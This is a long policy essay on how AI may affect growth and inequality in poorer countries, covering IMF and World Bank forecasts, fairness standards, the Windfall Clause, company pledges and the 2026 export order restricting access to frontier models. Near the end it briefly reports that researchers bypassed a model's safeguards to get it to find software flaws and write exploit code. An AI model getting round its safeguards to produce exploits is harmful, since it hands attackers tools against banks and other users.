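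Randomised trials in five African countries found that digital farm advice raised yields by up to 15%, and by 20–30% when farmers also had complementary inputs. This suggests that advice helps farmers much more when they can also buy inputs such as fertiliser.

Schools may benefit too. Schindler and colleagues cite a six-week programme of chatbot tutoring in Nigerian secondary schools that produced gains equal to roughly two years of schooling. The gain is strikingly large, but it may also reflect how little pupils normally learn in a year.

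A rise in the average can leave some people gaining much less than others. Suppose an AI tutor raises the scores of the strongest pupils in a class by 15 points and those of the weakest by 5. Everyone has learned more, but the gap between the strongest and weakest has grown by 10 points. Under Rawls's difference principle, this would be unjust only if spending the tutor's budget another way, such as on extra lessons for pupils who had fallen behind, would have helped the weakest more.

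Despite many pilot projects, there is little evidence on how AI affects health. The World Bank found that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of their care. Even if AI improves services, it may not make a country much richer. Rethink Priorities compares AI with M-Pesa, the Kenyan system for sending money by phone, which reduced poverty and helped families get through bad times. There is much weaker evidence that mobile money raised productivity across the economy. AI could similarly make people healthier without narrowing the income gap between countries.

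### Electricity, connections and institutions

About half the people in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable power, according to Schindler and colleagues. Outages are routine for 78% of firms and cost them 8.4% of their annual sales on average. In 2024, 38% of Africans used the internet, against 68% of people worldwide. According to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), nearly a third of the region's rural schools have no reliable electricity and more than two-thirds have no dependable internet, so most could not run an online tutor every day. Text messages and voice calls can get round part of the problem, which is why the World Bank recommends "small AI", cheap tools that work on basic phones.

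Poor infrastructure also protects some jobs, because a firm that can't run AI can't use it to replace its clerks. But it doesn't protect export jobs such as call-centre work, because the foreign clients have reliable power and can automate the work themselves. A country with poor infrastructure could therefore lose these jobs before it gets benefits such as AI tutors.

Institutions matter at least as much as digital infrastructure. Software that finds tax evaders is useful only if officials are willing to pursue powerful ones. Rethink Priorities also worries that cheap surveillance could let rulers suppress dissent for less than it costs to provide schools and clinics. In the past, elites often shared power and paid for education partly because they needed a productive workforce, and automation could remove that need. This is plausible for governments that depend on mining revenue, but less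 so for the typical African economy today. Schindler and colleagues estimate that current AI has limited relevance to about four-fifths of jobs in the region.

### Forecasts for AI much like today's

The World Bank claims that poorer countries could use AI to make a century's progress in ten years if governments quickly close the gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions. It expects the largest benefits to come from adapting AI to local languages and needs rather than simply importing it.

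The claim would be extraordinary as a forecast of income. Income per person in Sub-Saharan Africa has grown by about 1.4% a year over the past three years, according to allAfrica's *IMF Says Africa Needs New Growth Model to Lift Incomes* (2026). A century of growth at that rate would multiply incomes by four. Doing the same in ten years would require about 15% growth a year, faster than China managed in any decade of its boom. The claim makes more sense for particular services, such as weather forecasts for farmers or screening for tuberculosis. For the whole economy, the World Bank itself expects AI to raise productivity much less in developing countries than in advanced ones if developing countries' use of AI and mix of jobs stay the same.

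The World Bank is optimistic partly because AI is spreading quickly. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. This comparison slightly overstates AI's spread, because middle-income countries include China, India and Brazil, and opening a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganising a business around it. The IMF team estimates, mainly from activity on Windows computers, that about 9% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa use AI, compared with 30% in North America.

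The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. It could substantially raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies and 18.7% in rich countries. Poorer countries therefore seem to face much less risk for nearly the same benefit, but these estimates cover only existing jobs. They leave out jobs at the factories and call centres that foreign companies would have opened if not for AI, which is the loss that most concerns Rethink Priorities.

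The IMF team's estimate is higher, with 12.9% of African jobs at significant risk of replacement. It counts occupations that overlap more than most with AI's abilities and need less human oversight than most, so it does not really conflict with the World Bank's figure. Both estimates are rough, since a clerk in Lusaka may do quite different tasks from a clerk in London.

To forecast growth, Schindler and colleagues use a method that the economist Daron Acemoglu developed for the United States. They calculate the following for each sector, such as farming or finance, and add up the results:

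*Productivity gain = sector's weight × share of tasks AI can affect × share of users × saving on each task*

If AI can affect a quarter of the tasks in a sector, a tenth of firms use it, and it cuts the cost of those tasks by 30%, the sector's productivity rises by 0.75%. Because the shares are multiplied, having few suitable tasks and having few users each reduce a country's gain. Under current conditions, the IMF team finds that AI would raise productivity in Sub-Saharan Africa by only 0.2% over ten years, against about 1% in Europe and the Americas. Extra investment would bring the total effect on GDP to 0.4%. In allAfrica's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026), three IMF economists call the gain under current conditions "little more than a rounding error".

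The better-known estimate of about 4% describes a scenario in which much goes right:

- AI proves useful in more kinds of work, which adds 0.3 percentage points to productivity.
- Businesses and workers use it about as much as those in other emerging and advanced economies, which adds 0.8 points.
- It also raises productivity on farms, which employ about half the workforce, and this adds another 0.8 points.
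- Together with the original 0.2, these changes raise productivity by 2.1%, and the investment that follows adds a further 1.9% to output.

Almost all of the 4% therefore depends on better electricity, cheaper connections and more skilled workers. Most countries in the region would have to pay for these while aid is falling. Kurtenbach reports that the IMF expects aid to Africa to drop by another 12% this year, after a sharp fall in 2025. (What governments should buy first is a matter for "The means to test, govern and respond".)

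Even the full 4% would not transform the region, because it adds only about 0.4 percentage points to growth each year. If that continued after the first decade, income per person would double in about 39 years instead of 50. allAfrica reports that the IMF expects reforms to governance, business rules and markets to raise output by about 20% in five to ten years. Africans might also not receive all of the gain from AI, since GDP includes profits that foreign owners take home, and nearly half of the 4% comes from investment. For example, Microsoft and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, have announced a $1 billion data-centre campus in Kenya. Kenya's GDP would include much of the campus's output, though the profits would go to its owners.

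The gains would also differ within the region. South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya already have nearly half of Sub-Saharan Africa's data centres, and the IMF team expects skilled workers and formal businesses to benefit first. Small informal firms and villages without good connections are likely to fall behind.

All these estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Acemoglu's own estimate for the United States was a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got up to 6% using the same approach with more optimistic assumptions. The IMF team concedes that the usual assumption of a 30% saving on each task may be out of date, because newer studies have found gains of almost 60% for programmers.

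Rethink Priorities is more pessimistic about whether poorer countries will catch up. It argues that an optimistic forecast depends on three conditions: disease, heat and poor soils must be the main obstacles holding these countries back; AI must not make their governments much worse; and factory exports must remain possible or something must replace them. These conditions are too strict a test of whether AI will do any good, since a better malaria vaccine would save lives even if none of them held, but they are a more reasonable test of whether incomes will converge. Rethink Priorities expects real but partial gains, and thinks the most productive economies will get most of the increase in productivity.

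### If AI could do nearly all work

These forecasts are about AI that helps with some tasks and takes over others. The IMF team's measure of which jobs AI can affect comes from research published between 2021 and 2023, and it rates farming, construction and factory work as mostly unaffected. If AI and cheap robots could do nearly all work, people could keep their jobs only by costing less than the machines. Low wages might delay replacement, but workers would have to accept ever lower pay as the machines became cheaper.

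Abungu and colleagues expect poorer countries to do badly as AI advances. In their account, AI first takes over online work and then, through robots, manual work. Companies move production back to rich countries, poorer countries lose export income, and the gains go to places that already have the infrastructure and skills to use AI. Poorer countries, already dependent on richer ones, would then have even less bargaining power. This path to extreme inequality is believable, but Abungu and colleagues draw on other economists' predictions and don't estimate how likely or how large the effect would be.

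Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, think that many people would suffer well before a machine could do their jobs. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Banks, insurers, large buyers and governments increasingly use AI to decide whom to lend to, insure, buy from or help.
2. These systems favour people whose identity, transactions and work they can check and measure.
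3. Many informal workers and small producers in the Global South leave few such records.
4. So they lose credit, contracts and insurance even if their work is as useful as before.
5. Without credit and contracts they produce even fewer records, which makes it harder to get back in.

A farmer who sells good tomatoes for cash could lose her main customer in this way if a supermarket chain's AI buys only from growers with verified delivery records. She arguably has less to lose with banks, since most already ignore her. AI might help her borrow, because lenders could judge her by her phone use or by satellite images of her fields, as Rethink Priorities suggests. But the World Bank found shortcomings in algorithms that used mobile phone data to identify poor people for assistance in Bangladesh. The hypothesis is untested, and it could prove true of supermarkets but false of lenders.

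In Lechuga López and Lara's worst case, the world economy no longer needs poor people as workers or customers, and only their land and minerals are still in demand. Colonial powers, by contrast, exploited people because they needed their labour.

But being ignored does not by itself make people poorer. Malawians could still grow food, build houses and teach children for one another. They would be worse off if they could no longer earn the foreign currency to buy fuel and medicines, or if AI companies bought up land and energy that local people need. So the pessimistic case depends on trade and ownership as well as jobs. Lechuga López and Lara think a milder version is most likely, in which well-connected people in poorer countries prosper along with the rich world while informal workers gradually lose ground. In that case, money that went only to governments might never reach the people with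 the strongest claim to it.

In the best case, it would no longer matter where a person is born. A child in a remote village could have as good a doctor and teacher as one in New York, and a small country could have expert planners and engineers without waiting decades to train them. Poorer countries might then gain proportionally more than rich ones, since skilled people are what they lack most. AI would still need energy, minerals and land, which some poorer countries have in plenty and could sell. But Lechuga López and Lara point out that a perfect plan for farming achieves nothing if the government can't carry it out.

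Perhaps the most important uncertainty is how much the owners of such AI could charge. If many companies offered similar systems, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running them, and most of the benefit would go to users, including poor ones. The call centre's $2 million subscription might then cost a local bank $100,000. If one or a few companies controlled the best systems, they could charge each country nearly as much as the AI was worth to it. The country would get excellent doctors and teachers but keep very little of the gain, unless someone made the owners share it.

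## Sharing the gains

People who agree that the owners of advanced AI should share its gains can still disagree about who should get how much. Suppose a developer sets aside $18 billion a year for three countries: a small rich one, a large middle-income one and a poor one. The table divides the money by four standards of fairness. (The figures are invented, and everyone outside the poorest groups lives on at least $1,500 a year.)

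| | Rich country | Middle-income country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 million | 150 million | 30 million |
| Average income | $50,000 | $6,000 | $900 |
| Poorest group | none | 15 million on $800 | 20 million on $600 |
| Equality: the same for each person | $1.8 billion | $13.5 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Priority to the worst off | 0 | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| A minimum of $1,000 for everyone | 0 | $3 billion | $8 billion |
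| Reward for contribution | $10.8 billion | $6.3 billion | $0.9 billion |

Equal shares per person would be $90, which would raise the average income by 10% in the poor country and by about 0.2% in the rich one. If the money were instead split equally between countries, each would get $6 billion, or $300 a head in the rich country and $40 in the middle-income one. An egalitarian who cares about people's total incomes, not just this payment, would give the rich country nothing.

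Under a strict version of priority to the worst off, the first $4 billion goes to the people living on $600, raising their incomes to $800. The other $14 billion then raises both poor groups to $1,200. The donor can divide the money this way only by looking at individual incomes. A donor who looked only at national averages would send all $18 billion to the poor country, and 15 million people living on $800 in the neighbouring country would get nothing.

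The minimum costs $11 billion and leaves open who should have the remaining $7 billion, which the developer might keep. If the fund grew tenfold, the minimum would still cost $11 billion, while equal shares would rise to $900 each. The choice between a minimum and equal shares therefore matters more as AI becomes more valuable.

For the last row, suppose the rich country supplied 60% of the research, data and materials by market value, and the poor country 5%. Each person in the rich country then gets $540 and each person in the poor one $30. Market value may be a bad measure of contribution, as the case of the Nairobi data labellers suggested. *Democratising AI* (2023) also counts as a contribution the centuries of human effort behind the data that generative AI learns from. Most of those people are dead, and it would be hard to divide their work among today's countries. Their work probably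 belongs to everyone now, if it belongs to anyone, which leads back to equal shares.

Nearly all the theories of justice discussed earlier would support paying for the minimum if it is set at the level of severe need, but they differ on anything beyond that.

### Why very large gains might be cheap to share

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, avoid choosing between such standards. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change the weight people give to sharing, whatever weight they give it now. They arrive at three goals:

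- Universal benefit: everyone alive at the time should get some of the gains, because everyone will have been exposed to the danger. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but bears her share of the risk.
- Epsilon-magnanimity: society should meet any aim that people oppose only because of its cost, such as a basic income for all, once that takes a minute fraction of total resources. (Epsilon is the mathematician's symbol for a tiny positive number.)
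- Continuity: the transition should preserve order, and it should not concentrate or reshuffle wealth and power more than necessary.

Continuity would protect poorer countries if one company or state tried to take everything, but it would also tend to preserve a ranking in which they come last.

Bostrom and colleagues also appeal to self-interest. Most people value their first $10,000 far more than their hundredth $10,000, so before anyone knows who will build superintelligence, everyone has a reason to agree that the winner will share. This argument is weaker now than when they wrote it because the likely winners are clearer. The American and Chinese governments might still want insurance against losing to each other, but they have little reason to want it against losing to a country far behind in AI, such as Malawi.

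Bostrom and colleagues argue that economic growth could make sharing cheap. Paying $40,000 a year to each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would have cost about $304 trillion, far more than the world produced. If the world economy grew to $6 quadrillion, the same payments would take only 5% of it. That economy would be 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, depending on how one compares prices between countries, so reaching it would take about six doublings. Over the past century, world output per person doubled about every 35 years, but Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson's argument that after human-level AI, output could double every year or even every month.

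An extremely rich state might be able to give everyone on earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its income. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that it might not matter much whether such a state gives 0.1% or 10%, as long as it gives something.

Countries may fail to share the gains from AI even when they can afford to. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Giving each of them a dollar a day would cost about $256 billion a year, or 0.2% of world output (taken here as a round $120 trillion). The world could already afford this, yet in 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

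In defence of Bostrom and colleagues, most rich countries do give something, and 0.1% of an economy fifty times larger would equal 5% of today's economy. But their argument supports only a generous minimum. If everyone had $40,000 and a few owners had trillions, those owners could still decide nearly everything.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract in which AI companies voluntarily agree to donate part of their profits if they earn more than any company has before. A company may find it easiest to make this promise before it has earned the money.

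The amount a company owes depends on its annual pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Profits above 1% of world output count as a windfall, though small payments begin at 0.1%. Because these thresholds are shares of world output rather than dollar amounts, they rise as the world economy grows. Apple would have owed nothing in 2018, when its profits were about 0.06% of world output.

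As with income tax bands, each rate applies only to the profits inside its band. O'Keefe and colleagues offer their schedule as an illustration, not a firm proposal. The table applies it to a company with profits of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of world output.

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Profits in the band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
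| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | $2,400 billion | $250.8 billion |

The company would pay 0.209% of world output, or just over 10% of its profits. The roughly 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries could each get about $37 a year, or $46 if the fund left out China. That $37 would have bought less than two months of ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month in January 2025. If the money went only to people in extreme poverty, they would each get about $358 a year, or nearly a dollar a day.

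The result depends heavily on how many companies earn the profits. If five companies each earned profits equal to 0.4% of world output, the total would still be $2.4 trillion, but they would pay only at the 1% rate. Together they would pay $18 billion, or less than $3 per person. The clause is designed for a near-monopoly, and a poor country could lose its call centres to AI long before any company's profits reached 1% of world output.

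O'Keefe and colleagues think the fund should be global by default, but do not settle whether to divide the money by country, population or need. They want whoever distributes it to spend it effectively, answer for their decisions and give people everywhere some voice, for example through elections or a right to sue. They would also give the companies some influence, since otherwise few might sign. That influence could easily conflict with giving everyone a voice.

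The company would sign a contract with the organisations that are to distribute the money, so they could sue if it broke its promise. The contract would cover subsidiaries, so the company could not avoid paying by moving profits between them. Selling the AI to a company that had not signed would do little to avoid payment, because the sale price would count as profit. The small early payments are also meant to strengthen the contract legally, since a company that had already paid for years could hardly deny that it meant to be bound.

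American managers must act in their company's interest, but courts allow donations that could plausibly benefit the company, and judge the decision by what the managers knew at the time. An earlier version of *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) compares the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options seemed reasonable then, and later earned him over $5.3 billion.

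That version also estimates the cost of signing. For a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, the expected cost of all future payments was about $650 million in 2019. With a 20% chance, it would be $13 billion, and more if the profits came sooner. Signing would cost a company that now expects to automate most work far more than it would have in 2019, and O'Keefe and colleagues warned that this would make companies less willing to sign.

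### Money, shares, services or technology

Dennis and colleagues use "benefit sharing" to mean any effort to speed up other countries' access to the gains from AI. No single form of sharing suits all its supporters, because some want poor countries to grow faster, some want them to be less dependent on foreign technology, and governments of the leading centres may mainly want allies and customers.

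Money is the most flexible way to share the gains, because a government can spend it on nurses or fertiliser if it needs those more than AI. Choosing whom to pay is hard, because donors risk losing money to corruption if they pay governments, but if they pay people directly they make decisions that normally belong to the country's government. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell that preventing malaria does more good per dollar than giving cash.

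Unlike cash, shares in AI companies should rise in value if AI succeeds. Dennis and colleagues discuss a public fund that would buy shares along the AI supply chain and pay the dividends internationally. A country that lost its call centres to AI would then own part of what replaced them. But share prices can fall, and growing companies may pay no dividends for years. Non-voting shares also give a country no influence over what the company builds.

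Services include free or cheaper use of AI systems. About a million words in and out of a leading model cost about $18 in early 2025, which was 9% of average monthly income in India and 17% in Ethiopia. AI companies could charge less in poorer countries, as streaming companies already do, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international body to spread the technology, and cites the bulk contracts that health organisations negotiate for vaccines. Services can help people quickly, but the supplier can withdraw them (see "Access to frontier models and the power to withdraw it").

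Technology means the chips, data, trained staff and know-how to build AI at home. It does most for a country's independence, but it is the hardest to share. Chips are of little use without electricity and engineers, so a donor may have to provide several things at once. Sharing can also help people misuse AI, or bring more competitors into a race in which developers skimp on safety. Governments are least willing to share what they see as a military advantage. (A proposed Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building would pay for some of this.)

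Malawi would probably gain most from money and cheap services, because it lacks much of what it would need to use chips. India has the engineers to make good use of shared technology. Britain can pay for its own AI subscriptions and mainly needs assurance that nobody will cut off its access.

Leading states can also use sharing to put pressure on poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. The poorer country would be making concessions for something it would have had anyway. They also accept that sharing schemes may be unnecessary if AI keeps getting cheaper and spreads by itself. This is most likely for ordinary services and less likely for profits, because competition may reduce profits but will not distribute them.

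### What companies and governments have offered

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it would commit 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the company has not decided who will benefit, but that it might donate to charities or pay "specific populations". *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) reports that the board could add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline.

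Diamandis cites valuations of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, which would make the 5% worth $75 billion to $100 billion. That is very large for a philanthropic gift. But if the fund spent 4% of it each year, all in poorer countries, it would spend only about 50 cents a year per person there. The money could do a great deal for a few causes, such as malaria, but it could not give everyone a meaningful share.

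Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, Fortune (2026) reports. It adds that, according to critics, most signers of the Giving Pledge, a similar promise by billionaires, have not followed through. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pledged $1 billion in grants over a year (Beaty, 2026).

The larger plans for sharing AI's gains are meant for Americans. OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government up to 5% of its shares for a fund that would pay returns to citizens (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each major AI company, a portfolio worth about $7 trillion based on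 the figure in *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026). Even Sanders's plan would give Malawians nothing unless Congress chose to send some of the money abroad.

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation. If so, this helps explain why OpenAI offered shares to the US government rather than to poorer countries, most of which have little power to threaten the companies.

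International offers have been far smaller. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed $100 million to AI for development in Africa. Dennis and colleagues found no scheme in early 2025 large or inclusive enough to count as global.

### How the vaccine pledges turned out

The distribution of COVID-19 vaccines is probably the best recent test of a voluntary promise to share a scarce new technology. In 2020 governments and health organisations set up COVAX to buy vaccines in bulk and distribute them fairly. Many rich countries supported it, but they also signed their own contracts with manufacturers and took most of the early doses. India, home to COVAX's main early supplier, held back exports in spring 2021 when its own cases surged.

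COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered its billionth in mid-January 2022, when about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with about a tenth in low-income countries. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped run COVAX, credits it with preventing at least 2.7 million deaths.

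The scheme delivered about half of its planned doses by its own deadline and the rest up to two years late. This was much better than nothing, but earlier doses would have saved more lives. Hoarding by rich countries was part of the problem, but by 2022 many clinics also could not use doses as fast as they arrived.

AI is easier to share than vaccines in one respect, because a developer can copy a model almost for free, while every dose of vaccine has to be manufactured. But running the model takes chips, which can run short when demand is high. A government that thinks a model gives it a military advantage would also have a reason to withhold it that did not apply to vaccines.

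Governments have since tried to replace goodwill with binding terms. Under the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, countries would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers would share the resulting products. The target is for participating manufacturers to make 20% of their production available during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Negotiators still have to settle how this would work in a separate annex.

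In May 2026, governments gave themselves another year to finish the annex on sharing pathogen samples and data, according to Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026). African countries and the European Union have proposed rival plans. Both include legally binding contracts, but they differ on who should hold the samples and data and when a company's duty to share begins. More than 80 countries had already submitted draft contracts in December 2025. In November 2026, governments were still aiming to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

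Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, thinks the bargain is badly designed because companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere, so a country gains little leverage by attaching conditions to its samples. Love would impose the duty when a company seeks approval to sell its product, because governments control that step. The same probably holds for AI. A country that demands payment for training data is in a weak position if developers have already copied the data or can find something similar, but it can still set conditions on selling AI to its hospitals and banks. How much a small market can demand is a separate question (see "What bargaining power outside countries have").

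### Incentives, elites and broken promises

Companies may invest less if they have to give away part of the reward. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that their clause affects only profits that almost no company expects to earn, and that a company always keeps at least half of each extra dollar before tax. They add that slower innovation might be acceptable where the public bears much of the risk. In an essay quoted by Fortune (2026) in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that in a world transformed by AI the main challenge "won't be incentivizing growth" but sharing the benefits.

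The reply was more convincing in 2020. Investors who value an AI company at over a trillion dollars may well be counting on enormous profits, so a promise to give some away would lower what they would pay for its shares. They could also move their money to a rival that had promised nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting companies issue new shares whose claim on profits comes before the fund's. That would reassure new investors but leave less for the fund. A tax on every company would avoid the problem within one country, though its government would probably spend most of the money at home.

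Elites may also capture the money. A ruler who receives billions from an AI fund depends less on taxpayers, as does a ruler who sells minerals. Paying people directly bypasses the treasury, but a fund can miss those without bank accounts or identity papers, who are often the poorest. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend ordinary safeguards, such as requiring two people to approve each payment and rewarding whistleblowers. These would reduce theft more than favouritism, since a government can legally spend the money on its own supporters.

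Capture can also happen at the donor's end. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's fund but warned against the "arrogance" of earlier technology barons who thought success in business had taught them how to give. Poorer countries have a say in choosing the causes only if the company gives them one.

The most serious objection is that a company may break its promise once it is powerful enough. A company that earned 2% of world output could afford to fight any lawsuit for decades and lobby its government to change the law. O'Keefe and colleagues admit they cannot rule this out. They suggest giving the fund part ownership of the company, making the company pay the fund's legal fees, and giving the fund access to any AI that would help the company in court.

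Companies can also drop a promise well before it costs them anything. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their stake for the earliest investors, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit. Dennis and colleagues noted that by early 2025 OpenAI was reportedly planning to abandon this structure to attract more investment.

A company's promise is therefore safest if it hands shares to independent trustees now, because it will not have to choose to be generous again when the profits arrive. A government could still seize the shares or block payments abroad. Anthropic's plan would set aside shares early, but Pollard and Grantham-Philips describe the fund as an entity within the company, so outsiders would still rely on Anthropic to decide who gets the money.

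## Access to frontier models and the power to withdraw it

A country can receive money from an AI company and still have no use of its best models, or lose them overnight. "Access" can mean several things, and a country may have one of them without the others:

- Permission means that the developer, and the government it answers to, let someone use a model.
- Affordability means that the user can pay for the model and for the power, connections and staff it takes to use it.
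- Inspection means that outsiders may examine how a model works and how it performs in tests. A regulator needs this to judge a model's safety, and an ordinary subscription doesn't include it.
- Possession means holding a copy of the model that nobody else can switch off.

A hospital in Malawi that subscribes to a closed model has permission to use it and can afford it, but can't inspect the model and would lose access if the developer closed the account. A university that downloads an open-weight model can keep its copy permanently and examine it closely, but may not have the money for chips to run it. *Voice and Access in AI*, a white paper on poorer countries' part in AI, considers arrangements ranging from building a national model to "structured access", in which people use a finished model on terms its owner sets. Structured access is the realistic option for most poor countries today,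 so their access depends heavily on permission. In 2026, first Anthropic and then the US government refused that permission to most of the world.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it.

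Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public and instead gave selected organisations early use of it through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The 11 outside launch partners, all American, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got the model. Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million of free use in total, or about $2 million each if shared equally.

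Most South African banks had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to TechCentral's *Mythos forces South African banks onto high alert* (2026). Capitec, the country's largest retail bank by number of customers, had applied for access and was in talks with Anthropic by late April. Several large American banks reportedly had the model by then, while banking sources in Europe knew of no European bank that did. Some American banks complained that JPMorgan had an unfair advantage. At first, then, wealth did little to help banks outside the United States get access. This soon changed when British banks received Mythos at the end of April, Computer Weekly reported. In May, MyBroadband's *The threat every South African bank should be worried about* (2026) still described most South African firms as excluded.

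Not all the South African banks objected. Capitec's chief executive, Graham Lee, thought it "a very good thing" that defenders had the tool before attackers. Standard Bank said that developers should release such models broadly only once they understood the risks. It could perhaps wait because it employs more than 350 security specialists and works with outside firms that were testing frontier models, which is more help than most banks in poorer countries have.

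Anthropic widened the programme on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health-care providers, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) reports that India was one of the countries. In August the company began offering the newer Mythos 5 through security firms and set aside $35 million of free use for open-source developers to fix flaws (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026). In October it opened its Mythos models to a much wider range of applicants. A South African bank that missed the first rounds therefore had to wait up to six months for a regular way to apply.

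### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic was not the only one deciding who could use its models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the sequence:

- On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners.
- On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone in the world.
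- On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5. The first to get it back were American organisations.
- On 30 June the department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested older and weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but it says government testers also judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

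The legal basis was new as well. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. The June order nevertheless treated remote use as an export, and one customer with staff in Canada sued.

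The order probably did little lasting damage abroad. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals or ministries could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned mainly of interruptions at companies whose software called the new models, perhaps because it switched automatically to the latest model. A similar order would do far more harm if it came a year after a ministry had rebuilt its benefit system around a model.

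A second American supplier would have offered little protection. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 that same month to partners the US government had approved, at the government's request. The Commerce Department also kept the power to reimpose its controls on Anthropic if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

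American users lost Fable 5 too, and their complaints presumably gave officials a reason to settle the matter quickly. Next time, foreigners may be the only ones to lose access. If developers learn to check nationality, a government could cut off users in Lagos or London without disrupting its own voters' access.

### Why restrict a model, and who has a claim to it

The main argument for restricting access is that the models are dual-use, since a model that can find a flaw for a bank to repair can find the same flaw for a thief to exploit. The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) argues that attackers have the advantage for now, because finding and exploiting a weakness can take less time than repairing it. Each additional user also creates another opportunity for someone to steal access to the model. MyBroadband cites a Bloomberg report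 that unauthorised users had got into Mythos by 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced it.

Restricting access to a model may even help people who never get it. Banks in Lusaka and New York run much of the same software, so when Microsoft or a Linux developer fixes a flaw, the bank in Lusaka gets the fix in its next update. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, criminals would have had it before anyone had made those fixes.

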